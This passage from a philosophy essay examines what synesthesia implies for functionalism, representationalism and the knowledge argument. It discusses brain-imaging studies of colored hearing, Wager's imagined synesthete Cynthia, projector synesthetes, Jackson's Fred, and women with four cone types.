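A core made up of effects is easier to defend. An experience of green leads people to say "green", to pick out a matching patch, and to judge that what they see is closer to yellow than to purple. The reason to believe premise 3 is that the woman does these same things in response to both the word and the leaf. If the green she gets from "train" had none of the usual effects of green, she would not call it green or match it to a leaf, and Gray would have no grounds for calling the two alike. So the evidence for premise 3 is also evidence that the two experiences share much of their role. Even the alien color effect fits this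 pattern, because a green that comes with the word "red" interferes with naming red things, as one would expect a green in front of the eyes to do.

Gray could answer that the causes still differ, and that functionalists have always included causes. But functionalists count only typical causes, which is why green afterimages and hallucinated leaves haven't troubled them much, though either would serve in Gray's argument as well as colored hearing does.

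### Whether synesthesia is a malfunction

Colored hearing raises a difficulty for functionalism that afterimages don't. The word "train" makes the woman experience the same green every time she hears it, year after year. If she lives next to a station, she may hear the word more often than she sees that shade. The word would then be the most frequent cause of the experience in her, so a functionalist couldn't dismiss it as untypical because of its frequency alone.

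Macpherson describes a functionalist reply to this objection, which she calls normative functionalism. On this view, a state's role in normal or optimal conditions determines what kind of state it is. A state that normally results from looking at green things is still an experience of green when something else causes it, and synesthesia would be a case of abnormal functioning.

In *What synaesthesia really tells us about functionalism*, Richard Gray (2004) argues that Jeffrey Gray's evidence counts in favor of functionalism. Jeffrey Gray had stressed that synesthetic colors can be adverse to the functions that colors normally serve. Richard Gray replies that calling them adverse treats synesthesia as a dysfunction, and that nobody can identify a dysfunction without some idea of what the function is. His account also allows two experiences of the same type to have different causal histories,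 because only one of those histories has to be the normal one.

This is an effective reply to Jeffrey Gray, since he brought in evolution and adverse effects himself, but it is less persuasive as a general defense. Most synesthetes get along well, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that they do better than others on memory tests where their colors can help, so it would be strange to call their synesthesia a malfunction.

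Functionalists don't have to call synesthesia a defect, however. A heart makes a thumping noise, which is not what hearts are for, but the noise doesn't make the heart defective. Synesthetic green might likewise be a harmless by-product that forms no part of the role of color experience. But what the woman's experience is like would then depend partly on what color vision is for, or on what is normal for human beings, and not only on what is going on in her at the time. Some functionalists accept that willingly. Those who don't can appeal instead to the core role, which requires no view about what is normal.

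### What the scans of colored hearing showed

Gray wanted evidence for premise 3 beyond synesthetes' reports. If hearing a word activated the color areas of their brains, he would have some independent reason to think they were having the kind of experience other people have when they see colors.

An early attempt, *The physiology of coloured hearing* (1995), used PET, which measures blood flow in the brain with a radioactive tracer. Six women with colored hearing and six controls lay blindfolded and listened to spoken words and pure tones. The synesthetes experienced colors only when they heard words. Hubbard's *Synesthesia and functional imaging* (2013) reports that several regions toward the back of the brain were more active during words than during tones in the synesthetes but not in the controls. These regions did not include V4 or the earlier visual areas V1 and V2, though Hubbard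 adds that PET may not have been sensitive enough to detect activity there.

Gray's group tried again in 2002 with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen and gives a sharper picture. Different groups took part in different parts of the study, and Science News' *When brains wring colors from words* gives the totals as 13 women with colored hearing and 28 without. This time the color area, V4 or a neighboring area called V8, was more active when the synesthetes heard words than when they heard tones, but V1 and V2 were not. The controls showed no such difference, even after long training in imagining particular colors for particular words, which suggested that the synesthetes were doing more than picturing colors. Gray's group wrote that the findings gave synesthesia "an authenticity beyond reasonable doubt".

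Hupé and Dojat (2015), in *A critical review of the neuroimaging literature on synesthesia*, later reviewed the published scans and found a gap in this study. Ten synesthetes had responded to words at about the same place in the brain where a group of non-synesthetes responded to colored patterns. But when six synesthetes looked at the colored patterns, there was no significant activity at that place. Gray most needed this comparison, because Premise 3 concerns two experiences in one person. His 2006 study of the alien color effect also included it, with eight synesthetes, and the areas that responded to real colors did not overlap with those that responded to words. Neither study reported a direct statistical test of the difference between synesthetes and controls.

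Other groups have had similar trouble. Hupé and Dojat count six studies, including both of Gray's, that looked for an overlap between real and synesthetic colors. Five found none and the sixth was ambiguous. Across all 25 functional studies they examined, they found no clear sign of synesthetic color in the brain. Hubbard's group had reported in 2005 that V4 responded more strongly to letters in six synesthetes than in six controls, but according to Hupé and Dojat, the difference was barely significant, and only on a one-tailed test, which is more lenient than a two-tailed one.

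Van Leeuwen, Petersson and Hagoort (2010), in *Synaesthetic Colour in the Brain*, tested whether synesthetic color and real color involve the same neurons. Neurons respond less to a repeated stimulus. If the two kinds of color involve the same neurons, a letter that looks red to a synesthete should therefore weaken the response to a red square shown just afterwards. It did not weaken the response in the 19 synesthetes tested. The researchers concluded that the two kinds of color experience do not fully share a neural basis.

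These failures are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Most of the studies were small and could easily have missed a real effect, as Hupé and Dojat acknowledge. Synesthetes also vary, so averaging over a mixed group might hide the effect. *Automaticity and localisation of concurrents predicts colour area activity in grapheme-colour synaesthesia* reported stronger responses in the color areas of synesthetes whose colors had a more definite location, but several earlier studies had looked for such correlations and found none.

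There is also some doubt about what V4 activity would mean. *Neural correlates of imagined and synaesthetic colours* (2006) found that deliberately imagining colors activated V4 in both synesthetes and non-synesthetes. Synesthetic colors were instead accompanied by activity in an area that earlier work had linked to knowledge about colors. This is nearly the reverse of what Gray's group had found with its trained controls. *The role of conceptual knowledge in understanding synaesthesia* concludes that when V4 does respond in synesthetes, they may simply be imagining a color.

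Even if the green from the word and the green from the leaf involve different neurons, functionalists can't conclude that they are different experiences and that premise 3 is false, because on their own view a difference in neurons doesn't prove a difference in experience. They can fairly say only that Gray has not shown the two greens to be alike.

### Whether synesthetic green is ordinary green

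Without the scans, premise 3 rests mostly on what synesthetes say. D., a woman Ortmann described in 1933, saw a "pretty yellow green" when she heard the note B2 and a "dirty yellow-green" at D sharp. Auvray and Deroy, in *How do synesthetes experience the world?*, ask whether she meant the same thing by "green" as when she called a leaf green. *Exploring the functional nature of synaesthetic colour* notes that many synesthetes say their colors are as vivid as normal ones, though they readily tell the two apart.

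Their ability to tell them apart does not settle the matter, because they may be relying on something other than the hue. Nikolinakos (2020), in *The Synesthetic Experience of Color and the Grain Argument*, collects descriptions of synesthetic colors that form swirls, change size and shape with the pitch of a sound, or fill the whole visual field. Others have no location, as with one synesthete who said that Tuesday was yellow but that she did not see the yellow anywhere in particular. Premise 3 might still be true of her if it is only about the hue, but if it is about the whole experience, it is almost certainly false, since nobody sees a yellow lemon without seeing it somewhere.

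Macpherson thinks nobody has yet produced a case that meets Gray's requirements. The synesthetic experience has to be like seeing, and it also has to be the same as some ordinary experience. The evidence that synesthetic colors are like seen colors is strongest for colored letters, and it comes from both projectors' reports and experiments. In one experiment, Blake and colleagues used a color aftereffect. After looking back and forth between red columns and green rows for several minutes, a person sees the columns of a colorless grating as greenish and the rows as reddish. Synesthetes, including some who had never heard of the aftereffect, experienced it after looking at rows and columns of letters that were all printed in the same color but had different synesthetic colors.

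But projectors can usually see that a letter's ink is black as well as seeing its synesthetic color. One of them, A. D., said that both colors were on the shape "in the same location at the same time". Macpherson knows of no ordinary experience like that, so a letter that looks both black and red can't give a synesthete the same experience as anything she normally sees. Colored hearing avoids this problem because there is no ink, but the evidence that its colors are like seen colors is weaker. Applying the evidence from letters to colored hearing would be risky, because Curwen (2018), who reviewed eight imaging studies of colored hearing in *Music-colour synaesthesia*, doubts that a single mechanism underlies every form of synesthesia.

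Macpherson is right that Gray has the burden of proof and has not met it. But her point about letters shows only that the whole experience of a red-and-black letter is unlike any ordinary experience. Gray could reply that the red in it may still match the red we experience when we look at a tomato, which is all his argument requires.

Auvray and Deroy try to rule out this reply. Psychologists study synesthesia by listing pairs, such as the note B2 and green, and Auvray and Deroy think this habit has misled people into supposing that synesthetes have two experiences, the sound that everyone hears and a separate green. They argue that D. has one experience, which is richer than other people's. For most listeners a note has pitch, loudness and timbre, and for D. it would also have a hue. If so, D. has no separate experience of green to compare with the experience of a leaf, and Gray's argument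 requires one.

They give two main reasons. The synesthetic color always occurs attached to the experience of something else. It also interacts with that experience, as when synesthetes are slow to name the ink color of a letter, which would be expected if the two colors were aspects of one experience.

Neither reason is strong enough to block premise 3. The green of a leaf never occurs on its own either, since it always comes with a shape and a place, yet people easily compare it with the green of a car. Auvray and Deroy add that a synesthetic color is often a bare hue, without the lightness and saturation that ordinary colors always have. That would be a real difference, but D. distinguished a pretty yellow-green from a dirty one, and the synesthetes in the pupil study described earlier set the lightness and saturation of their colors with sliders. Two separate experiences can also interact,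 as when a headache makes it hard to read without becoming part of the experience of the page.

Still, on the single-experience view, Gray can no longer say that D. has one kind of experience both when she hears a note and when she looks at a leaf. He has to say that two otherwise very different experiences share an aspect. Functionalists can then ask what that aspect does in each case, and the answer will be much as before, that it leads D. to say "green" both times.

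### Colors that do not adapt away

Gray also used colored hearing against a more specific theory. In *Neural Plasticity and Consciousness*, Susan Hurley and Alva Noë ask why activity in a given brain area feels the way it does, for instance like seeing rather than hearing. They leave aside why it feels like anything at all. To answer the narrower question, they look at cases in which an area starts to receive unusual input.

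Under cortical dominance, the area then keeps producing the same kind of experience as before. For example, some people who have lost an arm feel a touch on the cheek as a touch on the missing arm. One possible explanation is that signals from the cheek spill over into the neighboring area that used to serve the arm, which still produces feelings of an arm. Under cortical deference, the area instead takes on the character of its new input. For example, the visual cortex is active in Braille readers as they read, but they feel touch.

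Gray observed that functionalists should expect deference. If the character of an experience depends on the role it plays between input and output, then rerouting the input should eventually change the character. Hurley and Noë hold that deference occurs when the new input gives a person new relations between movement and sensation to explore. They cite people with phantom limbs who use a mirror placed so that they seem to see the missing limb move when they try to move it. With practice the phantom often disappears, as though the brain area had stopped producing the old sensation.

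Colored hearing looks like a case of dominance, because sound reaches the visual cortex and the visual cortex goes on producing color. Hurley and Noë recognized the problem and compared synesthetes with people who wore Kohler's goggles, which tint one side of the visual field yellow and the other blue. The goggle wearers eventually stop seeing the tints, but synesthetic colors "persist instead of adapting away". Gray called this a "major obstacle" to their theory. Colored hearing begins early in life, so a synesthete has years to explore how sounds, words and colors go together. If experience could train a color away, we would expect alien colors to be among the first to go, because they conflict with the color names that evoke them.

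Hurley and Noë made two replies. The first is that synesthetic colors offer too little to explore. Someone wearing the goggles can turn her head and watch a wall change from yellow to blue, whereas a synesthete who hears "train" experiences green whatever she does. The second is that the visual cortex can't stop producing colors for sounds while it still produces them for things she sees, because the two functions are inseparable. This would explain the difference from blind Braille readers, whose visual cortex isn't also processing sight. But it also suggests that synesthetic colors should fade in people who lose their sight, and in 2012 Niccolai and colleagues published a case study of a blind person who has them.

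If the later imaging results show that the color areas are not active when synesthetes hear words, then colored hearing is not a case of cortical dominance, and Gray can't cite it as one. But that would not explain why the colors last. The goggle wearers lose their tints within weeks, while a synesthete may see green at the word "train" all her life, wherever in her brain the green comes from.

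## An imagined synesthete who sees red at middle C, and representationalism

Colored hearing is also a problem for representationalism, the view that what an experience represents determines what it is like. When the word "train" makes a woman see green, it is hard to say what the green represents. There may be nothing green in front of her, and the sound of the word isn't green. If the green represents nothing, what her experience is like depends on something other than what it represents.

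In 1999 the philosopher Adam Wager built an argument on this difficulty, which he called the "extra qualia problem". He imagined two sisters, Norma, who has ordinary senses, and Cynthia, who has colored hearing. When middle C is played, Cynthia hears the note just as Norma does, but she also sees a red bar six inches high and one inch wide. Wager argued that on some leading accounts of representation, both sisters' experiences represent the same thing, middle C. Representationalists would then have to say that the two experiences are alike, although only Cynthia's includes red.

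### What makes an experience represent red

Wager was arguing against externalists, who think that what an experience represents depends on its connections to things outside the head. A thermometer represents the temperature because its mercury rises and falls with the temperature. Similarly, an experience might represent red because red things reliably cause it, or because it evolved to indicate red things. Either way, two people with identical brains could have different experiences if their surroundings or their ancestry differed enough.

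That is hard to believe, but *Can Tracking Representationalism Make Sense of Synesthesia?* (Landers 2015) explains why externalism has considerable appeal. If what an experience is like is nothing more than what it represents, and representing is an ordinary physical relation between a brain and its surroundings, then qualia have a physical explanation.

Wager considered three externalist theories and changed Cynthia's story to suit each of them.

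### Covariation, and a synesthete blind from birth

On the simplest theory, a state represents whatever it covaries with, meaning whatever reliably causes it. Middle C causes both Norma's experience of the note and Cynthia's, which includes a red bar. So both experiences represent middle C, but they differ.

Wager anticipated that an externalist could reply that Cynthia's and Norma's experiences differ in what they represent. If Cynthia has also seen real red bars, then two things regularly cause her experience of red. It would represent "red bar or middle C", and nothing in Norma's experience of the note represents that. Wager therefore stipulated that Cynthia has been blind from birth. Only middle C ever causes the experience of red in Blind Cynthia, so her experience again represents exactly what Norma's does.

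The philosopher Richard Gray, who also defended functionalism against Jeffrey Gray, replied in 2001 that this begs the question. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the exchange, he argued that Wager had assumed that a person could have synesthetic colors without ever having had ordinary color experience. An externalist can deny this. If a state represents red only through some connection with red things, then Blind Cynthia does not experience red at middle C, and nobody blind from birth could have colored hearing. Wager conceded the point but still found it more natural to suppose that Cynthia's experience would be very different from Norma's. Richard Gray had been less firm a year earlier, writing in his doctoral thesis, *Synaesthesia*, that a blind synesthete "seems a possibility".

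Real people are unlikely to settle this. Someone who went blind as an adult would not be a suitable test case, because she would have seen red before. Someone blind from birth might report an extra experience when she hears middle C, but she would never have learned which experiences other people call "red". The closest real case may be a color-blind synesthete, described in *Martian Colours* (Gatzia, 2008), who reports colors he never sees in objects.

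Wager also gave a version of his argument in which Cynthia need not be blind. One synesthete said of the shapes that sounds gave her that "they are part of what hearing is". If the red is likewise part of Cynthia's hearing, then her whole experience of the note has only one cause, even if she has seen many red bars. Auvray and Deroy's view that synesthetes have one enriched experience rather than two might seem to support him. Gray answered that synesthetes can tell the color from the sound, which is why they find their experience unusual. But he could have granted that there is only one experience. A single experience of a tomato represents both its roundness and its redness, so an externalist can still ask what the red in Cynthia's experience represents.

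Ordinary, sighted synesthetes raise serious problems for the simple theory, even without Blind Cynthia. If a sighted synesthete's red represents "red bar or middle C", then it does so even when she is looking at a red bar in good light, which is very odd. On this theory she could also never be wrong in seeing red at middle C, since anything that regularly causes a state counts as part of what the state represents. *Synesthesia as a Challenge for Representationalism* (Brogaard 2015) gives an example outside synesthesia. The scent of a perfume may regularly call up an image of someone's face, but the image does not represent the perfume. Landers concludes that representationalists who want to account for synesthesia have to give up covariation as their theory of content, and that seems right about the simple version.

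### Tye's theory, and a duplicate with no past

Few externalists hold the simple version. Michael Tye, Wager's main target, added a condition in 1995. On his account, a state represents red if, in optimal conditions, a person is in that state when and only when something red is present, and because it is present. In other conditions, the same state can occur with nothing red present, and then it misrepresents. For creatures that evolved, what their senses evolved to do also matters.

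This gives the externalist an answer to the case of Blind Cynthia. She inherited a visual system that evolved to respond to colors, and middle C sets off the response that evolved for red. So her experience wrongly represents something red, while Norma's represents only the note. The same answer applies to sighted Cynthia. Gray's main reply to the extra qualia problem is that the red in synesthesia is a misrepresentation, much like a green afterimage.

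Auvray and Deroy object that synesthetic colors vary systematically with the external world, as perceptions do, so classing them with illusions is awkward. But illusions can be just as systematic. A straight stick, for example, looks bent whenever it is halfway in water.

Gray's reply has a different weakness. He relied on brain scans to argue that a synesthete's visual system is in the state it is meant to be in when it represents a visible property. Hupé and Dojat's review showed that the scans do not establish this. If the color areas are not responding, a representationalist needs another reason to say that the state has the function of indicating red. For sighted synesthetes, that reason might be that the state draws on stored knowledge of colors they have seen. Blind Cynthia has no such knowledge, so in her case the reply depends entirely on what Wager stipulates about her brain.

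For his second case, Wager borrowed a thought experiment from Donald Davidson. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, produces an exact physical duplicate of a living man. The duplicate, called Swampman, has no ancestors, so nothing in him evolved to do anything. Tye did not want to deny that Swampman has experiences, so he allowed covariation to determine what Swampman's states represent.

Wager's Blind Swamp Cynthia is a creature of this kind, a duplicate of Blind Cynthia. The state that represents red in Blind Cynthia has no evolved function in Blind Swamp Cynthia, and only middle C ever causes it, so it seems to represent middle C. On Tye's theory, her experience of the note should then be like Norma's, with no red in it, though her brain does exactly what Blind Cynthia's does.

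Gray answered that the conditions are not optimal. Middle C puts Blind Swamp Cynthia into two states, one in the hearing areas of her brain and one in the visual areas, and he thought that a stimulus can't covary with several states in optimal conditions. He suggested that she might have no conscious perceptual experience at all, though he admitted that readers might doubt that a few extra neural connections could have this effect. Wager replied that Tye accepts that conditions can be optimal in such cases. A creature with a backup visual system, for instance, could have two independent states that represent the same thing. Wager's argument is stronger, because anyone who looks at a cube while holding it is in two states that covary with its shape, and nobody thinks there is anything wrong with either.

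Gray's other, better reply was to ask why we should suppose that the extra state is an experience of red. We suppose so because activity in the visual areas accompanies color experience in ordinary people. But ordinary people have seen colors, or at least had ancestors who did, and externalists think this history is what makes the activity an experience of color. Perhaps Blind Swamp Cynthia only hears middle C, through two brain states instead of one.

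An externalist can say this consistently, but it has a drawback. Blind Swamp Cynthia would make all the same remarks as Blind Cynthia, including that the note comes with something that isn't a sound, and the externalist would have to say that Blind Swamp Cynthia's remarks are false or meaningless.

### Dretske's theory, and a color with a use

On Fred Dretske's theory, a system represents a property only if it has the function of indicating that property, and evolution gives the senses their functions. Swampman and Blind Swamp Cynthia have no evolutionary past, so the theory implies that they have no experiences. Blind Cynthia's extra state does represent red, because it belongs to a visual system that evolved to indicate colors. Similarly, if a crossed wire makes a car's fuel gauge swing to "full" whenever the headlights come on, the gauge wrongly represents the tank as full rather than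 representing the headlights as on.

So Wager needed a case in which the function itself changes. He imagined a species whose main predator is practically invisible but makes distinctive sounds. Members with colored hearing experience those sounds more forcefully, notice them more often and leave more offspring. Over many generations the species loses its sight but keeps the brain mechanisms for color. Wager claimed that the color middle C causes in these creatures now has the function of indicating middle C. Their experience of the note would then represent exactly what an ordinary person's does, so by Dretske's theory the two experiences should be exactly alike, even though only the creatures' experience includes a color.

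Gray doubted that colors would help such creatures, since they might just as easily distract them from the sounds. His main reply was that a useful state need not have a function of this kind. He mentions Cutsforth, a blind synesthete who saw colors when he touched things. In 1921, Cutsforth and a colleague, Wheeler, argued that these colors could represent properties of the objects because Cutsforth used them appropriately. Gray thought that a blind man might well read Braille with the help of his colors, but that they would still misrepresent the dots. Likewise, the colors would protect Wager's species by drawing attention to sounds, but representing the sounds would still be the function of hearing.

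That is a fair point about Cutsforth, whose colors had no evolutionary history of helping anyone to read. It is less convincing about Wager's species. A penguin's wings descend from wings that were for flying, but they are now for swimming, because natural selection has kept them for that. If selection has kept the colors for thousands of generations because they accompany the sound of a predator, a follower of Dretske can hardly insist that they are still for indicating red. Wager's argument requires only one possible species in which the colors' function has changed.

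A better reply for Dretske's followers is to accept the change of function and deny that the creatures still experience color. As their ancestors' visual states became sound detectors, the experiences would have become experiences of sound. Most people will find this very strange, but as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, someone who already accepts that Swampman feels nothing is unlikely to mind this implication about Wager's creatures. The case shows how much weight Dretske gives to history, but it gives his followers no new reason to change their minds.

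### Colored pains

Gregg Rosenberg made a similar objection in 2004 with a more familiar kind of experience. He was defending a much larger theory, on which, as Kind explains in *Panexperientialism, Cognition, and the Nature of Experience*, experience exists throughout nature. One of his examples was people who see colors when they are in pain. Suppose that a synesthete and an ordinary person have the same injury. Their pains might both represent damage of the same intensity and duration in the same place. But only the synesthete also sees orange, so their experiences seem to differ even though they represent the same thing.

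Some real synesthetes experience colors when they feel pain. Brogaard describes a woman of forty whom the neurologist Isador Coriat wrote about in 1913. A hollow pain was blue to her, a sore pain red, a deep headache vivid scarlet and a superficial headache white. The colors were usually shapeless masses, but a pain in a jagged or round area gave her a color of the same shape.

Torin Alter replied to Rosenberg in 2006 that a person who represents damage as orange already represents it differently from other people. She represents either something that they don't or the same thing in a different manner. The difference between seeing a snowball and touching it is no problem for representationalism, because only touch represents the snowball as cold.

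Alter's reply explains why the case need not refute representationalism, but it needs more support than he gives it. If every difference in experience automatically counts as a difference in what the experience represents, then no difference in experience could count against representationalism. Alter therefore needs an independent reason to say that the woman's experience represents scarlet. Tye and Dretske can offer one, because her visual system evolved to indicate colors and she has seen scarlet things. On the simple covariation theory, though, her experience of scarlet might represent only "scarlet thing or deep headache".

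Appealing to a different manner of representing is riskier. A representationalist could say that Cynthia and Norma both represent middle C, each in her own way, as sight and touch both represent the shape of a cube. Auvray and Deroy point out that this conflicts with many representationalists' claim that experience is "transparent", meaning that when we try to attend to our experience of a tomato, we find only the tomato's redness and roundness. If so, any extra red that Cynthia finds should be a property that her experience attributes to something. Representationalists who accept transparency should therefore say that she represents something red that isn't there.

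### Colors that float in front of the page

Brogaard thinks that the older arguments rely too heavily on untested intuitions about synesthesia, and she bases her own on projectors, synesthetes who see their colors out in space. She and her colleagues tested ten volunteers who said they were projectors. All ten passed the Synesthesia Battery, but only three met her strict criteria for being projectors, which included a visual search task and a test with letters of varying contrast. Those three answered a detailed questionnaire about where they saw their colors and how these combined with the color of the ink.

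Two of the projectors she has studied are central to her argument. M sees a transparent volume of brownish orange in front of a black R, and it stays with the letter when she moves her eyes. When B looks at a black 2, she sees a greenish yellow about 20 cm in front of her eyes, and it moves with her gaze as an afterimage would. Neither ever has the impression that the letter or digit itself is colored.

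Brogaard's argument, applied to M, runs as follows:

1. If an experience visually represents a thing as having a certain color, then attending to the thing regularly makes it look that color.
2. The R never looks orange to M, however closely she attends to it.
3. So her experience does not represent the R as orange.
4. But the orange is part of what it is like for her to see the R.
5. So what her experience is like is not just a matter of what it represents.

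The conclusion needs the further premise that M's experience could represent nothing else as orange. A representationalist will say that it represents an orange volume floating in front of the letter. Brogaard replies that an experience can represent only what could also be true, and that no experience of this kind is ever true in normal conditions. Real orange smoke in front of an R, she says, would look different. That may well be true of smoke, which swirls, but Brogaard gives no reason to think that M's experience could not match the look of a smooth, tinted sheet of glass. And even if nothing real could look quite like that, people can have experiences of things that could not exist, as M. C. Escher's drawings show.

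She also argues that M's experience would then be a very unusual illusion. In an illusion, a real object normally appears to have a property it lacks, as when red light makes a white table look red, and here there is no such object. That is a good reason to call the orange a hallucination instead, as Macpherson has suggested. Brogaard answers that reductive representationalists have no good account of hallucinations either. If experiences represent real objects, it is unclear what a hallucination represents, and if they represent unreal ones, the theory no longer explains experience in terms of the physical world. Dretske would reply that the senses represent properties and need no particular object to attribute them to. But even if hallucinations do refute representationalism, synesthesia would add nothing to the problem, as Brogaard accepts.

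A representationalist could also deny that M's experience is perception. Nanay, in *Synesthesia as (Multimodal) Mental Imagery*, holds that all synesthesia is some form of mental imagery. Brogaard cites Stroop interference and shapes that pop out of a display as evidence that projectors perceive their colors, but we have seen that neither is strong evidence. Her better evidence is that a synesthete called JC rated his colors as weaker when the printed letters were fainter. Still, classifying the orange as imagery would not help representationalists much, because imagery has a phenomenal character too, and they would still have to say what it represents.

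### How much depends on stipulation

Wager wanted a counterexample from real life because he distrusted arguments that rely on intuitions about what is possible, but even Cynthia is somewhat idealized. Auvray and Deroy doubt that there are any pure projectors who consistently see a patch of definite size in a definite place. The later cases are a woman blind from birth, a creature made by lightning and a species that never existed. Each was a response to an externalist theory that could handle the previous case. Real synesthetes are enough to challenge the simple covariation theory, but defenders of Tye's and Dretske's theories can treat synesthetes' colors as misrepresentations. Ned Block's argument from ordinary differences in color vision is a harder problem for these two theories, because it is much less plausible that so many people with normal sight are misperceiving.

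None of Wager's cases poses much of a threat to internalists, who think that what is in the head is enough to determine what an experience represents. William Lycan took this point of view when he said of Cynthia that "vision is telling her that there is redness dead ahead". There is no redness ahead, so her vision is wrong. Blind Cynthia and Blind Swamp Cynthia have identical brains, so an internalist can say that both represent red. Weak representationalists, who hold only that every experience represents something, can even accept that Cynthia and Norma represent the same thing. But neither group can explain qualia entirely by the brain's relations to its surroundings, and the prospect of such an explanation was the main attraction of externalism.

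Tye has called his opponents "qualia freaks", suggesting that anyone who rejects representationalism must believe in the private, ineffable and intrinsic qualia that Dennett attacked. Brogaard denies this, because B's greenish yellow is a way things appear to B, and psychologists can investigate it by asking B where it is and whether it moves. Brogaard allows that the experience represents greenish yellow and denies only that it represents the digit, or anything else in the outside world, as having that color. Her view is closer to Dretske's than she makes it sound, since he too can say that B's experience represents a color without attributing it to any particular object. They disagree about whether B could represent greenish yellow if her visual system had never had the function of detecting it in things like lemons and leaves.

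## People who report colors that others have never seen

Most synesthetes see familiar colors where other people don't see them. Anna sees the letter A as red, the color of tomatoes, so Ben has at least some idea which color she means. But a few people, real and imaginary, report colors that others have never seen, and Ben would have nothing in his own experience to compare with those.

### Fred, Mary and the knowledge argument

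In *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982), the philosopher Frank Jackson invented the best-known imaginary case, a man called Fred who can make every color distinction that other people make, and one more. Given a heap of ripe tomatoes, he sorts them into two roughly equal piles. If someone shuffles the tomatoes while he is blindfolded, he produces the same two piles once he can see again. He calls their colors "red₁" and "red₂" only to fit in with how others talk. To him they are two different colors, as unlike as yellow and blue. Physiologists find that his eyes separate two groups of wavelengths in the red part of the spectrum as sharply as other people's eyes separate yellow from blue.

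Jackson thought we should accept that Fred sees at least one color we can't. If we refused, we would be like the villagers in H. G. Wells's story "The Country of the Blind", who ridicule a sighted visitor's claim to have an extra sense even though he avoids ditches and wins fights. Jackson then used Fred to argue against physicalism:

1. We could know every physical fact about Fred, including how his eyes and brain work and what functional role each of his states has.
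2. We would still not know what his extra color is like.
3. So there is a fact about Fred's experience that is not a physical fact.
4. So physicalism is false.

To support step 2, Jackson imagined that surgeons learn to give everybody a visual system like Fred's. People would be excited to find out at last what Fred had been trying to tell them, so they could not have known it all along.

Jackson called Fred and his new color "essentially rhetorical devices", because the same argument works with familiar colors. His other example, Mary, is a brilliant scientist who has to study the world from a black-and-white room, through a black-and-white television. She learns every physical fact about what happens when people see ripe tomatoes or the sky. Jackson thought that she obviously learns something when she leaves the room and sees colors herself, and that her earlier knowledge was therefore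 incomplete. Philosophers call this the knowledge argument, and most of them discuss it using Mary rather than Fred.

Thomas Nagel had argued that no amount of physical information could tell us what it is like to be a bat. Jackson made a different argument about Fred. He argued that if physicalism were true, we wouldn't need to imagine Fred's color, because we would already have all the information. We can't be Fred, and we may not be able to imagine his color, but physicalism doesn't imply that we could imagine it.

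In 1982 Jackson also held that qualia are epiphenomenal, meaning they have no effect on the physical world. On this view, something in Fred's brain causes his extra quale and also makes him sort the tomatoes and say "red₁". The sorting can still be a sign of the quale, as a falling barometer is a sign of a storm it doesn't cause. But Fred would say the same things about red₁ if the quale were missing, so it's hard to see how he could be reporting it.

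Jackson eventually rejected his own conclusion. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he accepts that we could in principle deduce the redness of our reds from enough information about the physical nature of our world, however strong the knowledge argument seems. He had come to think that we know what red is like only because seeing red affects us, for instance by leaving memories. That is a good reason to give up epiphenomenal qualia, but it doesn't show which step of the argument about Fred is wrong.

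### A color-blind synesthete's "Martian" colors

The human retina normally has three types of cone, the light-sensitive cells used for color vision. S, M and L cones respond best to short, medium and long wavelengths. Ramachandran and Hubbard's 2001 paper *Synaesthesia* describes a synesthete with deficient S cones. He had difficulty telling purples from blues, but he said he saw digits in colors he could never see in the real world, which he called "Martian colors". The paper mentions only purples and blues, although Gatzia presents him as someone who can't see reds and greens.

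Ramachandran and Hubbard suggested that the fault was in his eyes and that the color areas of his cortex were intact. They supposed that the color circuitry in V4 is largely innate. If the neighboring area that recognizes digits activates V4 directly, it could produce colors that signals from his cones never produce. They also took his report as evidence that synesthetic colors aren't memories of childhood toys, since he couldn't remember colors he had never seen.

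This explanation is ingenious, but the only evidence that the man sees such colors is his own report. The Synesthesia Battery would not help much, because he sees its palette with the same deficient cones. He may also have seen purple occasionally, even though he has trouble telling it from blue. And Hupé and Dojat found no clear evidence from brain scans that V4 produces synesthetic colors in anyone.

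Even if he is right that the colors are new to him, they may not be new to other people. The blog Conscious Entities (2007) raises the problem of how we could know whether people with normal vision see them every day. If the V4 explanation is right, they should be ordinary purples or blues. But Ramachandran and Hubbard (2003), in *The Phenomenology of Synaesthesia*, say that some synesthetes with normal color vision also notice an odd tint in their synesthetic colors. Ramachandran and Hubbard attribute the tint to signals that skip the early stages of color processing, and conclude that what a color is like depends on those stages as well as the final ones. If so, an intact V4 might not be enough to give the man ordinary purple, and his colors could be strange to everyone.

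He could narrow down the possibilities by comparing his Martian colors with colors he sees normally. Purple looks both reddish and bluish to most people, so if he said that his 7 was somewhere between red and blue, its color would probably be purple. If he said that it was not reddish, greenish, yellowish or bluish, he would be describing something more like Fred's new color. Such descriptions need careful questioning, however. Other synesthetes told Ramachandran and Hubbard that a digit was "reddish blue" but not purple. They saw the two colors in separate splotches, but without that detail, their description could be mistaken for a report of an impossible color.

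### Women with four types of cone

Jackson suggested that Fred might have an extra type of cone, and some women do. The genes for M and L cones are on the X chromosome. About 6% of men are mildly color-deficient because they have an altered version of one of these genes. About 12% of women inherit an altered gene on one X chromosome and the normal genes on the other. Each cell uses only one of the two chromosomes, at random, so these women's retinas contain a mosaic of four cone types. In *Tetrachromacy*, Jordan and Mollon (2019) credit the physicist Hessel de Vries with first suggesting that such women must be tetrachromats.

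Most people are trichromats, who can match any light with a mixture of three others. A tetrachromat would need four, because her color vision has an extra dimension. Having a fourth type of cone is not enough, since her brain must also keep the signals from those cones separate from the rest. Konstantakopoulou, Rodriguez-Carmona and Barbur (2012) found signs that the brain may pool signals from the altered cones with those from the most similar normal type. A woman whose brain did this would not gain the extra dimension.

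Jordan, Deeb and colleagues (2010), in *The dimensionality of color vision in carriers of anomalous trichromacy*, tested whether carriers can make distinctions that trichromats can't. On each trial, a participant saw three brief flashes. Two were pure orange light (590 nm), and the third was a mixture of red and green light. She had to pick out the mixture. To any trichromat, the mixture looks exactly like the orange at some proportion of red to green. The researchers tested each of 90 combinations of proportion and brightness three times, and played white noise through headphones to cover the clicking of the shutters.

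Of the 25 carriers who took this test, 24 showed some sign of the usual confusion. The other, known as cDa29, made no errors and did equally well two months later. Guessing correctly on all 270 trials, with three choices each, is practically impossible, so she almost certainly sees a difference.

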